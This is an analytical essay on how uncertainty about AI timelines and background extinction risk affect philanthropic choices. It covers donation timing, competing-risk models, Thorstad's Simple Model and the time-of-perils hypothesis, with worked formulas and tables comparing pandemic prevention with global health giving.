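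A donor who is unsure when AI will transform the world can spread donations over several years. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that money stops mattering after this point, called the singularity, and would like to give equal amounts every year until then. That would mean giving 20% of the money each year if the singularity were certain to come in five years, and 10% if it were certain to come in ten. A donor who thinks the two dates are equally likely splits the money in half and follows one plan with each half, giving 15% of the total a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, the donor gives about 20% in the first year and less in each later one.

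Like Cook's model, this one treats extinction and a world of plenty as the same event. It also leaves out investment returns. A commenter thought this was a serious omission, because some funds that bet on AI had done so well that it might be reasonable to expect returns of 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a few very good years are no evidence that the next few will be as good, since other investors can see the same record and will already have bid up prices.

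Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought suggest in its July 2026 podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, that a donor who invests with advanced AI in mind could plausibly multiply the money by 10 to 100. They argue that most philanthropic money should wait for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely quickly. Donors could then pay AI systems to do work that charities now struggle to hire people for. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

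With returns that large, the risk of extinction matters little. Money that grows tenfold, with a 20% chance of extinction before it is spent, has an expected value of eight times the original sum. The risk would have to exceed 90% for waiting to be worse than giving now, assuming a dollar does as much good later as it does today.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) disputes that assumption. MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget by the end of 2029, but Carol N thinks it should be 30% to 50%. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as quickly as the donor's investments. In Carol N's example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of $1 trillion in annual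 funding. If a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding, waiting makes that impact 50 times smaller, even with no risk of extinction.

The assumption about shares seems reasonable for a field such as AI safety, where a limited number of good projects compete for money. It fits cash transfers less well, because a poor family gains about as much from $1,000 whether or not donors also help other families. Transfers of a trillion dollars a year would eventually reduce the benefit of another $1,000, because the recipients would already be much richer.

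A commenter on Carol N's post quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is much more critical of waiting to give. Mowshowitz argued that saved money will do little good if everyone is dead, and little if things are going well, because funding will then be abundant. Carol N attributed part of his disagreement with MacAskill to how much each thinks is at stake apart from extinction. MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, so money spent on influencing which of them happens could be worth more than money spent on preventing extinction. This gives donors who want to shape the world after AI a reason to save, but it is a much weaker reason for donors who plan to buy bed nets.

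For donors to global health, the value of saving money to give later depends on whether there will still be poor people whom it can help. In the discussion of ScienceMon's question about giving quickly, Caleb Maresca worried that AI could make most human labour almost worthless. Billions of people might then have no work or savings, while owners of capital earned more from it than ever. Money saved now would then be very useful. Cook thought it more likely that capital would be useless, because AGI would most likely lead to human disempowerment or extinction, and even a good outcome would probably look nothing like today's economy. If Maresca is right, a donor's savings lose all their value if everyone dies but could do a great deal of good otherwise. Cook's view implies that donors should give sooner, since they would gain little from saving in either case.

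## Why does high background risk lower the value of reducing any one risk?

The benefits of work that makes human extinction less likely, such as preventing an engineered pandemic, last longer than those of any school programme. If the work succeeds, it saves everyone alive at the time and allows all later generations to exist. For a donor who counts those generations, most of the value lies centuries away, and another danger may kill everyone before then. A project's background risk is all the extinction risk that the project does not reduce. A single 20% risk of extinction from AI lowers the value of a school or a new crop by at most a fifth. If that risk recurs every century, it can lower the value of pandemic prevention by more than nine tenths.

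Similarly, curing one disease extends a patient's life less when the risk of dying from other causes is high. Suppose a heart condition has a hazard rate of 10% a year, and all other causes of death have a combined rate of 2%. The patient can expect to live about eight more years, and a cure would raise that to 50. If the patient also has an aggressive cancer that raises the combined rate for all other causes to 50%, the same cure would increase life expectancy only from 20 months to 24.

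### Competing causes of death

*A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks* (Chang 2002) gives the formula behind these figures. If every hazard rate stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the sum of the rates. A small percentage cut in one rate therefore raises life expectancy in proportion to that cause's share of the total. The heart condition makes up five sixths of the risk for the patient without cancer, but only one sixth for the patient with cancer. Chang inferred that in a country with many deadly diseases, a programme against one of them would achieve little at first.

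National death rates are consistent with this. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models* (2006) cites research by Vaupel and Yashin, who found the lowest cancer death rates in the countries with the most cardiovascular disease. Heart attacks and strokes probably kill many people there who would otherwise have died of cancer later.

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin argued in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (1999) that competing risks also affect how people look after their health. If a woman knew that one disease would kill her at 50 and that another would otherwise kill her at 70, she would gain nothing by delaying the second. Once a public programme prevents the earlier death, protecting herself against the later one becomes worthwhile. A programme against one disease may therefore also reduce deaths from others, in which case evaluators who count only deaths from the targeted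 disease will underestimate the programme's benefit.

Their evidence came from tetanus vaccination. According to Mwabu's *The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (2008), they used household surveys from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe and found that vaccinating pregnant women had a strong effect on their babies' birth weight. The vaccine doesn't affect weight directly, but it makes babies more likely to survive, which gives mothers a stronger reason to invest in prenatal care, and better care raises birth weight.

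Mwabu found a similar association in a Kenyan survey of more than 10,000 households, although only 54% of the children had a recorded birth weight. Mwabu tried to correct for the possibility that vaccinated women would have sought better care anyway, but lacked the data to test whether extra care explained the heavier babies. The evidence for these spillovers is suggestive, and it concerns mothers responding to a change in their own children's prospects. It doesn't show that governments would do more about pandemics if AI became safer.

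Chang disputes part of the theory. When nobody knows which disease will strike first, reducing the risk from any one of them adds something to life expectancy, even if another is much more dangerous. The same is true of extinction risks, so preventing pandemics keeps some of its value unless an AI catastrophe is certain.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that under reasonable assumptions a background risk of death lowers the amount a person would pay to reduce another risk. The effect can be substantial when the background risk is large but is negligible when it is small. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* (2024) calls it a "why bother" effect.

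### The Simple Model

The philosopher David Thorstad made a similar argument about humanity as a whole in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), building on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad later published a revised version as *High risk, low reward*. Both use what Thorstad calls the Simple Model, and their formulas agree.

The model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Multiplying each century's value by the chance that humanity is still alive at its end, and adding up the results, gives

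value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If v is the value of one century, the future is worth 999v at an extinction risk of 0.1% a century but only 4v at 20%, however long the Earth stays habitable. Will MacAskill has written of 5 × 10¹⁶ future people, assuming that 10 billion at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years. With a 20% risk in each century, the expected number falls to about 40 billion.

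Now suppose a project reduces the risk in this century but not in later ones. Surviving this century secures the century itself, worth v, and a future after it worth v(1 − r)/r. The total is v/r, which is 5v at a 20% risk and 50v at a 2% risk.

A relative reduction cuts the risk by a fraction of itself, f, so it raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is

fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v, which is also a gain of 0.5v. The two opposing effects that Ng described, a larger danger to remove and a less certain future to save, balance exactly. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than v.

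An absolute reduction, which lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, is worth fv/r, so it is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth ten times as much.

People who argue that extinction risk is high usually want to persuade others to reduce it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that this argument may help their opponents. But the paper also notes that a lower risk may be harder to reduce. If AI is dangerous because companies neglect cheap precautions, taking ten percentage points off a 20% risk could be easier than taking one point off a 2% risk. The model measures the value of a reduction but not the resources needed to achieve it.

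Thorstad also uses the model to question much larger estimates. Nick Bostrom argued that if 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, then lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This assumes that surviving once secures the whole future. But Bostrom's future lasts a billion years, and danger could return in each of its ten million centuries. The risk would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have one chance in 100 million of lasting that long.

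A value of v or less can still be very large by ordinary standards. With 10 billion people alive, a century contains 10¹² years of life, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 10¹¹ life-years. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best health charities save a life for several thousand dollars, which Thorstad converts to roughly $100 per life-year. At that price, the reduction would be worth up to $10 trillion. *High risk, low reward* gives the contrasting example of a project that lowers the risk by one trillionth. In the Simple Model, this project is worth about one year of one person's life, so lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

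### What if later centuries are better?

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people will be alive or because their lives will be better. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the Nth century is worth N times as much as this one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth N² times as much. A relative reduction in this century's risk is then worth

fv/r with linear growth, and fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth.

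In both cases the level of risk matters again, because the most valuable centuries are far away and a high risk makes it unlikely that anyone reaches them. The table gives the value of a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk. In an appendix to the published paper, Thorstad added the case of cubic growth, which might apply if humanity spread through space in every direction.

| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
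|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth increases every figure, but it does most for people who think the risk is low. Under quadratic growth, the work is worth about 11,100 times as much at a 0.2% risk as at a 20% risk. (Thorstad's text gives "almost 10,000" in both versions of the paper, though the figures in the table are the same.)

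Exponential growth can overturn the result. If value grows by a fixed percentage forever and the growth outpaces the risk, the expected value of the future is infinite. At a 20% risk per century, growth of 25% per century (only 0.22% a year) would be enough. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to last forever. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Much richer people are also not proportionally happier. This is a good reason to reject endless exponential growth, but the table shows that the answer depends strongly on the kind of growth assumed instead.

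If the background risk is high, preventing extinction may do less good than global health work, even under very optimistic assumptions about space. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on global health with spending it to make humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years. Tarsney's model assumes that survivors then settle the stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Under that assumption, preventing extinction does more good only if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century.

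### What if the work lowers the risk in every century?

Some projects, such as a new treaty or international agency, could prevent catastrophes for a long time. If one eliminated all extinction risk for N centuries, it would be worth Nv in the Simple Model, because humanity would gain N safe centuries and then face the same future as before.

A project that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth

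f/(1 − f) × v/r

When the risk is 20%, permanently reducing it by a tenth is worth five ninths of v, and permanently reducing it by nine tenths is worth 45v. When the risk is 2%, each reduction is worth ten times as much. Only a project that eliminated the risk forever would have infinite value, and Thorstad doesn't know of any proposal that could do that. It is hard to believe even that an institution founded now will still be reducing risks in a thousand years.

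### AI and one other danger

The Simple Model combines all dangers into one. To find out what AI does to the value of other work, we have to separate them. Let a be the chance that AI kills everyone in a given century, and b the chance that another danger does, such as a pandemic. Both return every century, and neither makes the other more likely. The chance of surviving a century is then

S = (1 − a)(1 − b)

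Surviving this century is worth v/(1 − S), because 1 − S is the total risk. Cutting b by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by (1 − a)fb. The 1 − a is there because preventing a pandemic saves nobody if AI kills everyone in the same century. The reduction is therefore worth

(1 − a)fbv/(1 − S)

Suppose the chance of extinction from a pandemic is 1% per century and a project cuts it to 0.9%. With no risk from AI, the project is worth 0.1v. With a 20% risk from AI, it is worth about 0.004v, or 26 times less.

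Most of the difference comes from the risk in later centuries. The chance that AI kills everyone this century lowers the project's value by a fifth. Because the danger returns in every later century, the value of survival also falls from 100v to 4.8v, a factor of about 21. If the danger ended soon, as the time of perils hypothesis supposes, the loss would be much smaller.

| AI risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Value of cutting the pandemic risk by a tenth | Fall in value because of AI |
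|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100v | 0.1v | – |
| 2% | 34v | 0.033v | 3 times |
| 20% | 4.8v | 0.0038v | 26 times |
| 50% | 2v | 0.001v | 101 times |

The AI risks in the table are the totals from the low, middle and high profiles, but here the risk recurs every century instead of falling in a single period. Even a 2% AI risk cuts the value of pandemic prevention to a third, although Eeckhoudt and Hammitt found that small background risks barely affect what a person would pay for safety. Over many centuries, the reduction depends on the size of the AI risk relative to the pandemic risk, and 2% is twice the 1% pandemic risk.

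This is consistent with the Simple Model, in which the level of risk made no difference to the value of a relative reduction, because f in that model is a fraction of the total risk. If pandemics are the only danger, cutting their risk by a tenth removes a tenth of the total and is worth 0.1v. If AI adds a 20% risk, the total is 20.8%, and the same work lowers it by 0.08 percentage points, or about 0.4% of the total, so the work is worth about 0.004v. In both cases, the value is v multiplied by the share of the total risk that the project removes. Chang's formula gives a similar result for a patient with several diseases.

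The risks may not be independent. AI could help terrorists design a pathogen, and a war between great powers could make both AI and biological weapons more dangerous. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models* describes a similar overlap in medicine, where many of the habits that cause heart disease also cause cancer. If pandemic defences would stop some of the attacks that AI makes possible, they reduce both a and b, and the formula underestimates their value.

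Using a single best guess for the AI risk can be misleading. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI risk is 20% per century and a 10% chance that it is zero. The expected value of the pandemic project is

0.9 × 0.0038v + 0.1 × 0.1v ≈ 0.0135v

If the donor averaged the risks first, the AI risk would be 18% and the project would appear to be worth 0.0044v, less than a third of its expected value. Three quarters of that expected value comes from the 10% chance that AI isn't dangerous.

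Extremely large futures can have the same effect. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² people. Even if a donor thinks such a large future is very unlikely, it could outweigh everything else in the average. Some philosophers consider it fanatical to base decisions on tiny chances of enormous gains. A donor who agrees has more reason to take the 26-fold fall seriously.

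### A biosecurity estimate with background risk included

Thorstad tested the effect of background risk on a well-known estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction from biological threats. They assumed that spending $250 billion to improve health systems worldwide over a century would cut this risk by 1% of its initial level. They put the loss from extinction at about 10¹⁶ life-years, or 10 billion people living for a million years.

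Since no such catastrophe has ever happened, they estimated its probability in three ways:

- At a 2008 conference, participants' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one.
- A study of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens led to a range of 0.00016% to 0.008% per century. This assumes that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would cause extinction.
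- Extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks gave 0.005% to 0.014% per century.

The cost per life-year is the $250 billion divided by the expected number of life-years saved. At a 2% risk, this is $250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents.

Thorstad recalculated the costs with a total extinction risk of 20% per century. Surviving this century then gives humanity five expected centuries instead of the 10,000 in the original estimate. Every cost rises 2,000-fold if the spending reduces the risk only in this century, and about 400-fold if it reduces the risk in all future centuries.

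| Basis for the biological risk | Original cost per life-year | 20% total risk, benefit in every century | 20% total risk, benefit in this century only | 1% total risk, benefit in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
| Pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $62,500–$3.1 million | $3,100–$156,000 |
| Past wars and attacks | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $36,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

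Thorstad's upper figures for the survey are ten times lower than the table's because Thorstad copied the survey's lowest risk as 0.5% instead of 0.05%. The table uses the correct figure. Its last column also caps the biological risk at 1%, because the risk from one danger can't exceed the total risk.

The figures for this century alone are probably the fairest, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost of one century of protection. With a total risk of 20%, none of these figures is as low as GiveWell's $100 or so per life-year. With a total risk of 1%, only the survey's higher estimates give a cost below $100. A donor choosing between biosecurity and bed nets could therefore change their mind because of a risk that neither project reduces. A government might still pay for the health systems, because rich countries often consider anything under $100,000 per healthy year of life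 reasonable.

Part of the increase comes from the pandemic risk itself, rather than from AI or other background dangers. If engineered pandemics have a 2% chance of killing everyone in each century, humanity can expect only about 50 more centuries even if nothing else threatens it. That raises the cost from 12.5 cents to $25. Raising the total risk to 20% per century multiplies the cost by another ten, to $250. For the lower estimates of biological risk, background dangers account for a much larger share of the increase.

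A commenter on *There's a typo in the title of this post*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, reasonably objected that Thorstad had found debatable assumptions about future risk rather than mistakes in moral mathematics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie based the length of humanity's future on how long *Homo erectus* and typical mammal species lasted. A donor who expects a 20% risk from AI in every century can't rely on that evidence, or on Ng's historical evidence.

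Background risk makes much less difference to donors who care mainly about people alive now and in the near future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculated costs with a discount rate of 1% a year, which removes nearly all the value of distant generations. With the survey's estimates, saving a year of life cost between $770 and $30,000 at that rate, and between $1,300 and $52,000 at 5% a year. An AI risk of 20% per century is equivalent to adding 0.22 percentage points to the yearly discount rate, so it would raise these costs only slightly.

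### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Funders usually compare a project's benefit with its cost while treating every other danger as fixed. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this method fails when society faces several possible catastrophes, such as bioterrorism, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Averting all of them may not be worth the cost, even if averting each one alone would be. For example, if society would give up 30% of its income to avert any one of five catastrophes, it still couldn't give up that much for each of them, because the total would be 150% of its income.

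Assessing projects separately can also lead society to do too little. Suppose that AI and pandemics each have a 10% chance of causing extinction each century, and that one project could permanently lower the AI risk to 1% while another could do the same for pandemics. In the Simple Model, the future is worth 4.3v with neither project, 8.2v with one and 49v with both. If each project costs the equivalent of 5v, neither is worth doing by itself, because it would add only 3.9v. Together they would add 45v at a cost of 10v.

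Because AI risk causes the 26-fold fall in the value of pandemic prevention, any work that makes AI safer also makes it more valuable to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and every other cause of extinction. The increase depends on how long the improvement in safety lasts. With a pandemic risk of 1% per century, permanently halving the AI risk from 20% to 10% more than doubles the value of pandemic prevention, from 0.0038v to 0.0083v. If the AI risk falls to 10% in this century but returns to 20% afterwards, the value rises by only an eighth.

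Preventing pandemics also makes AI safety more valuable, but the effect is much smaller. Cutting a 20% AI risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v if there is no other risk and 0.095v if there is also a 1% risk from pandemics. Donors to pandemic prevention therefore have far more reason to care about the level of AI risk than donors to AI safety have to care about the level of pandemic risk. Even so, taking one percentage point off this century's AI risk is worth only about a quarter more than taking one point off its pandemic risk (0.048v compared with 0.038v).

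## How much changes if the danger ends soon?

The 26-fold fall in the value of pandemic prevention depends on the risk from AI staying at 20% in every century. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger to end fairly soon. They think humanity is in a time of perils, in which existential risk is high now but will become very low if we survive this period.

The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations invent technologies that could destroy them. Some set limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit called our time the hinge of history and thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous. Toby Ord's estimates also imply that the risk will fall. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six over the next hundred years and gives humanity about an even chance of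 never suffering one. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would drop below a half within four centuries. For both of Ord's figures to be right, the risk in all later centuries combined can be only about 40%.

### How long the danger lasts and how far it falls

Thorstad turned the hypothesis into a model. Humanity faces a high extinction risk, r, in each of the next N centuries. If it survives them all, the risk drops to a much lower level and stays there for good. As in the Simple Model, each century is worth v. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and does nothing about later risks, is then worth

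fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N − 1) × f × (value of a safe future)

The part before the plus sign is the value the project adds during the dangerous centuries, and it is never more than v. Any value much beyond that must come from the part after the plus sign, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. This part is the product of the cut in this century's risk, fr, the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, (1 − r)^(N − 1), and the value of the safe future that follows. That future is worth 99v if the later risk is 1% per century and 9,999v if it is 0.01%.

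The table gives Thorstad's results for a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The text of both the working paper and the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%. That is a slip. The formula gives 16v at 0.1% and 160v at 0.01%, as Thorstad's own table does.)

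In the Simple Model, where the danger never ends, the same project is worth 0.1v. The time of perils can therefore make it 1,600 times more valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. A later risk of 0.01% per century is a demanding assumption because Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone at about that level, so practically all the danger humans create would have to disappear.

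Thorstad illustrates why the length of the danger matters by comparing two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life. The other faces it for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend a lot to improve that chance. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the days they have left.

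If the time of perils is short, a higher risk can also make reducing it more valuable. The main term in that value rises with the risk per century, r, until r reaches 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. With two dangerous centuries, that point is a risk of 50% per century. If there are two dangerous centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v when the risk is 20%, but only about 20v when it is 2%. With 20 dangerous centuries, the same cut is worth 3v at a 20% risk and nearly 14v at 2%. Vanderbilt University covered the published paper in *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). In this model, the optimism has to be about later centuries, while pessimism about the present one can strengthen the case for acting.

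### Dangers that come once and dangers that return

Whether AI fits the model depends on what kind of danger it poses. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which last as long as humanity remains in some condition, from transition risks, which come from moving to a new condition. A heart defect that could kill a patient in any year is like a state risk, because every year of waiting adds to the total danger. An operation to repair the defect is like a transition risk. It may be more dangerous than several years of waiting, but a patient who survives it doesn't have to go through it again.

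Asteroids are a recurring risk, because the chance of a collision grows the longer we stay on one planet without defences. People often treat AI as a one-off risk because they expect a single decisive transition, in which humanity builds machines more capable than itself and either keeps or loses control of them. Humanity may not get a second attempt if it loses control. If it keeps control, it will have working methods of control and very capable help against any dangerous system that somebody builds later.

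The danger from a new technology can continue after humanity survives the transition that introduced it. Nuclear weapons have remained a danger ever since their invention, and the risk has risen and fallen with relations between the nuclear powers. AI could remain dangerous in the same way if each new generation of systems, or each new developer, brings another chance of disaster.

The difference is very large for the pandemic project, which cuts a 1% risk by a tenth and is worth 0.1v without AI. Now let humanity face the 20% AI risk once, in this century, and never again. The project loses a fifth of its value, but the survivors can look forward to the same future as before, worth 100v, so it is still worth

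0.8 × 0.001 × 100v = 0.08v

The same 20% removes a fifth of the project's value if humanity faces it once and about 96% if it returns in every century. Between these extremes, the loss depends on how many centuries the AI danger lasts:

| Centuries with a 20% AI risk | Value of cutting this century's pandemic risk by a tenth | Share of value lost because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1v | – |
| 1 | 0.08v | 20% |
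| 2 | 0.064v | 36% |
| 5 | 0.034v | 66% |
| 10 | 0.013v | 87% |
| Every century | 0.0038v | 96% |

A donor who is unsure when dangerous AI will be built can easily mistake a one-off risk for a recurring one. Suppose there is a one in three chance that somebody will build it this century, and a 50% chance that building it would kill everyone. If nobody has built it by the end of the century, the chance that somebody builds it in the next century is one in four, then one in five, and so on. The risk of extinction is about 17% this century and, if the AI still hasn't been built, 12.5% in the next. Anyone who saw only these two figures might expect similar risks for a very long time. But humanity faces this danger only once, so the total risk from AI can never exceed 50%.

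### What a small chance of lasting safety is worth

Donors don't have to be confident that the danger will end for this possibility to affect their decisions. So far, the risk of a pandemic has continued at 1% per century after the danger from AI has passed. Suppose instead that surviving the arrival of AI would bring the total risk from every cause down to 0.01% per century. Surviving this century would then be worth about 10,000v instead of 100v, and the pandemic project would be worth

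0.8 × 0.001 × 10,000v = 8v

If a donor thinks there is only a 5% chance of this, and a 95% chance that the 20% AI risk and the 1% pandemic risk return in every century, the expected value of the project is

0.05 × 8v + 0.95 × 0.0038v ≈ 0.4v

That is over 100 times the project's value if the dangers are certain never to end, and four times its value in a world with no AI risk. About 99% of the value comes from the possibility that the donor considers unlikely. The mixture argument applies here as it did in the earlier example, where a 10% chance that AI isn't dangerous supplied most of the value.

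*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the argument with less favourable numbers. Its author, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, supposes that there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it if we prevented some particular catastrophe. Preventing the catastrophe would then be only 100 times less valuable than if it guaranteed a safe future. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this reduction isn't enough to make ordinary charity the better choice when the future at stake is millions or billions of times larger than the present.

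Martin Weitzman showed a similar result in the economics of discounting. When the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate largely determines the value of the very distant future, because higher rates reduce that value to almost nothing. With extinction, we can also describe this as learning from survival. If the donor who began with a 5% credence in lasting safety could look again after 10 centuries and find humanity still alive, the credence should rise to 30%. After 20 centuries it should be above 80%. Long survival would be very unlikely if the risk were 20% every century, so most of the futures in which humanity lasts a long time are ones in which the risk fell.

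The arithmetic is correct, but two of its inputs need care. One is the assumption that the fall in risk is "lasting". If the AI danger returned for just one century in every ten, with almost no risk in between, surviving this century would be worth about 50v instead of 10,000v. The pandemic project would then be worth 0.04v, and a 5% credence in this scenario would contribute only 0.002v. Even a fall in risk that lasts for nine centuries would therefore give the mixture argument almost no support.

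The other is the assumption that the pandemic risk this century is the same whether or not the world later becomes safe. The societies most likely to bring risk down permanently may be the careful ones, which already have good defences against pandemics. If this century's pandemic risk is only 0.1% in those worlds, a project that cuts it by a tenth is worth 0.8v there, and the 5% credence contributes 0.04v instead of 0.4v. A donor who multiplies the average risk reduction by the average value of the future would then overestimate the project's value, because the project reduces risk most in reckless worlds, while the long futures are mostly in careful ones.

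### Is this just gambling on tiny probabilities?

Many people distrust any argument in which an unlikely outcome supplies nearly all the value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call one version of this reasoning recklessness. A reckless theory implies that however good a sure benefit is, and however tiny the chance of getting something better, some prize is large enough to make the gamble the right choice. They call the problem a paradox because the alternatives are also hard to accept. A theory that rejects recklessness must either sometimes give up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

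The obvious reply is that 5% isn't tiny. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. But 5% is the chance that the world can become safe, and the pandemic project makes a difference only if several other things also happen. It has to prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, AI must not kill everyone, and the safety must last. The chance of all this is

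0.001 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.00004,

or one in 25,000. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes the same distinction for work on AI. A Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an absurdly large reward, so that a simple expected value calculation tells you to hand it over. A high probability of doom doesn't show that AI safety is different, because what counts is the chance that your own contribution changes the outcome. Thornley thinks this chance is large enough for work on AI, since a small number of people make the key decisions and many others are in a position to influence them.

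People act on chances smaller than one in 25,000. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. Thinkers who would ignore very small probabilities have proposed thresholds ranging from one in 100,000, which the Marquis de Condorcet suggested, down to one in two quadrillion. The pandemic project as a whole is above all of these thresholds. A donor who pays for a thousandth of it has a one in 25 million chance of making the difference, which is below the higher thresholds. It seems odd for a project to be worthwhile when one foundation pays for it but a reckless gamble when a thousand people share the cost, so it is probably better to judge the project as a whole.

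A more serious objection is that 5% may be far too high. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues that people too often give a bold claim a probability such as 1% without new evidence for it, and then let the size of the stakes do the rest. The versions of the time of perils that produce very large values combine four claims:

- Existential risk is very high now, for example 10% to 20% this century.
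- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that all four together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. One could tell countless specific stories about the distant future, and most must have very low probabilities because they can't all be true. Thorstad gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. We don't give that a 1% chance just because it would matter a great deal if it happened.

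Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whose use of the 1% figure Thorstad had criticised, replied in the comments that the carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils. Chappell's 1% was also meant to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who think the true probability is negligible. The comparison with the carols does seem unfair, because almost nobody wants to be tied up and sung at, while nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and people can be expected to work towards it. A donor who fears AI already accepts the first of the four claims, and so only needs to estimate how likely the other three are, given that the risk is high now. The probability of all three is 12.5% if each has an even chance once the ones before it are true, and 0.1% if each has a one in ten chance.

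The pandemic project's value depends heavily on the credence given to lasting safety. At about 1.2%, the project is worth 0.1v, the same as if AI posed no danger. At 0.1%, it is worth about 0.012v, so AI still removes almost nine tenths of its value. At one in 100,000, the mixture argument adds only 2% to the 0.0038v that the project would be worth without it. A donor therefore can't settle the project's value just by observing that the credence shouldn't be zero.

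Thorstad also objects to using the argument repeatedly. Someone might rely on it once for the time of perils, again for enormous future populations, and again for the moral theory that makes distant people count. Each use multiplies the value by another small probability, and enough of these multiplications make even a very large value small. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* noted that the original case for preventing extinction depended only on dangerous technology and a large future. The repaired case also depends on a technology that can reduce every other risk to nearly nothing, which funders who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept.

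### If safe AI would end the other dangers too

Pandemic prevention is worth 8v because of the hope that safe AI will protect humanity from engineered viruses, nuclear war and asteroids. But if that protection comes soon, today's work on those dangers matters only in the years before it arrives. The 8v figure assumes that a pandemic could still kill everyone at any time in the next hundred years. If the danger ends sooner, prevention has less risk to remove.

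A pandemic risk of 1% per century is about 0.01% a year. Cutting it by a tenth therefore prevents a 0.001% chance of extinction each year. If humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving AI and reaching a future worth 10,000v, each year of protection is worth

0.8 × 0.00001 × 10,000v = 0.08v

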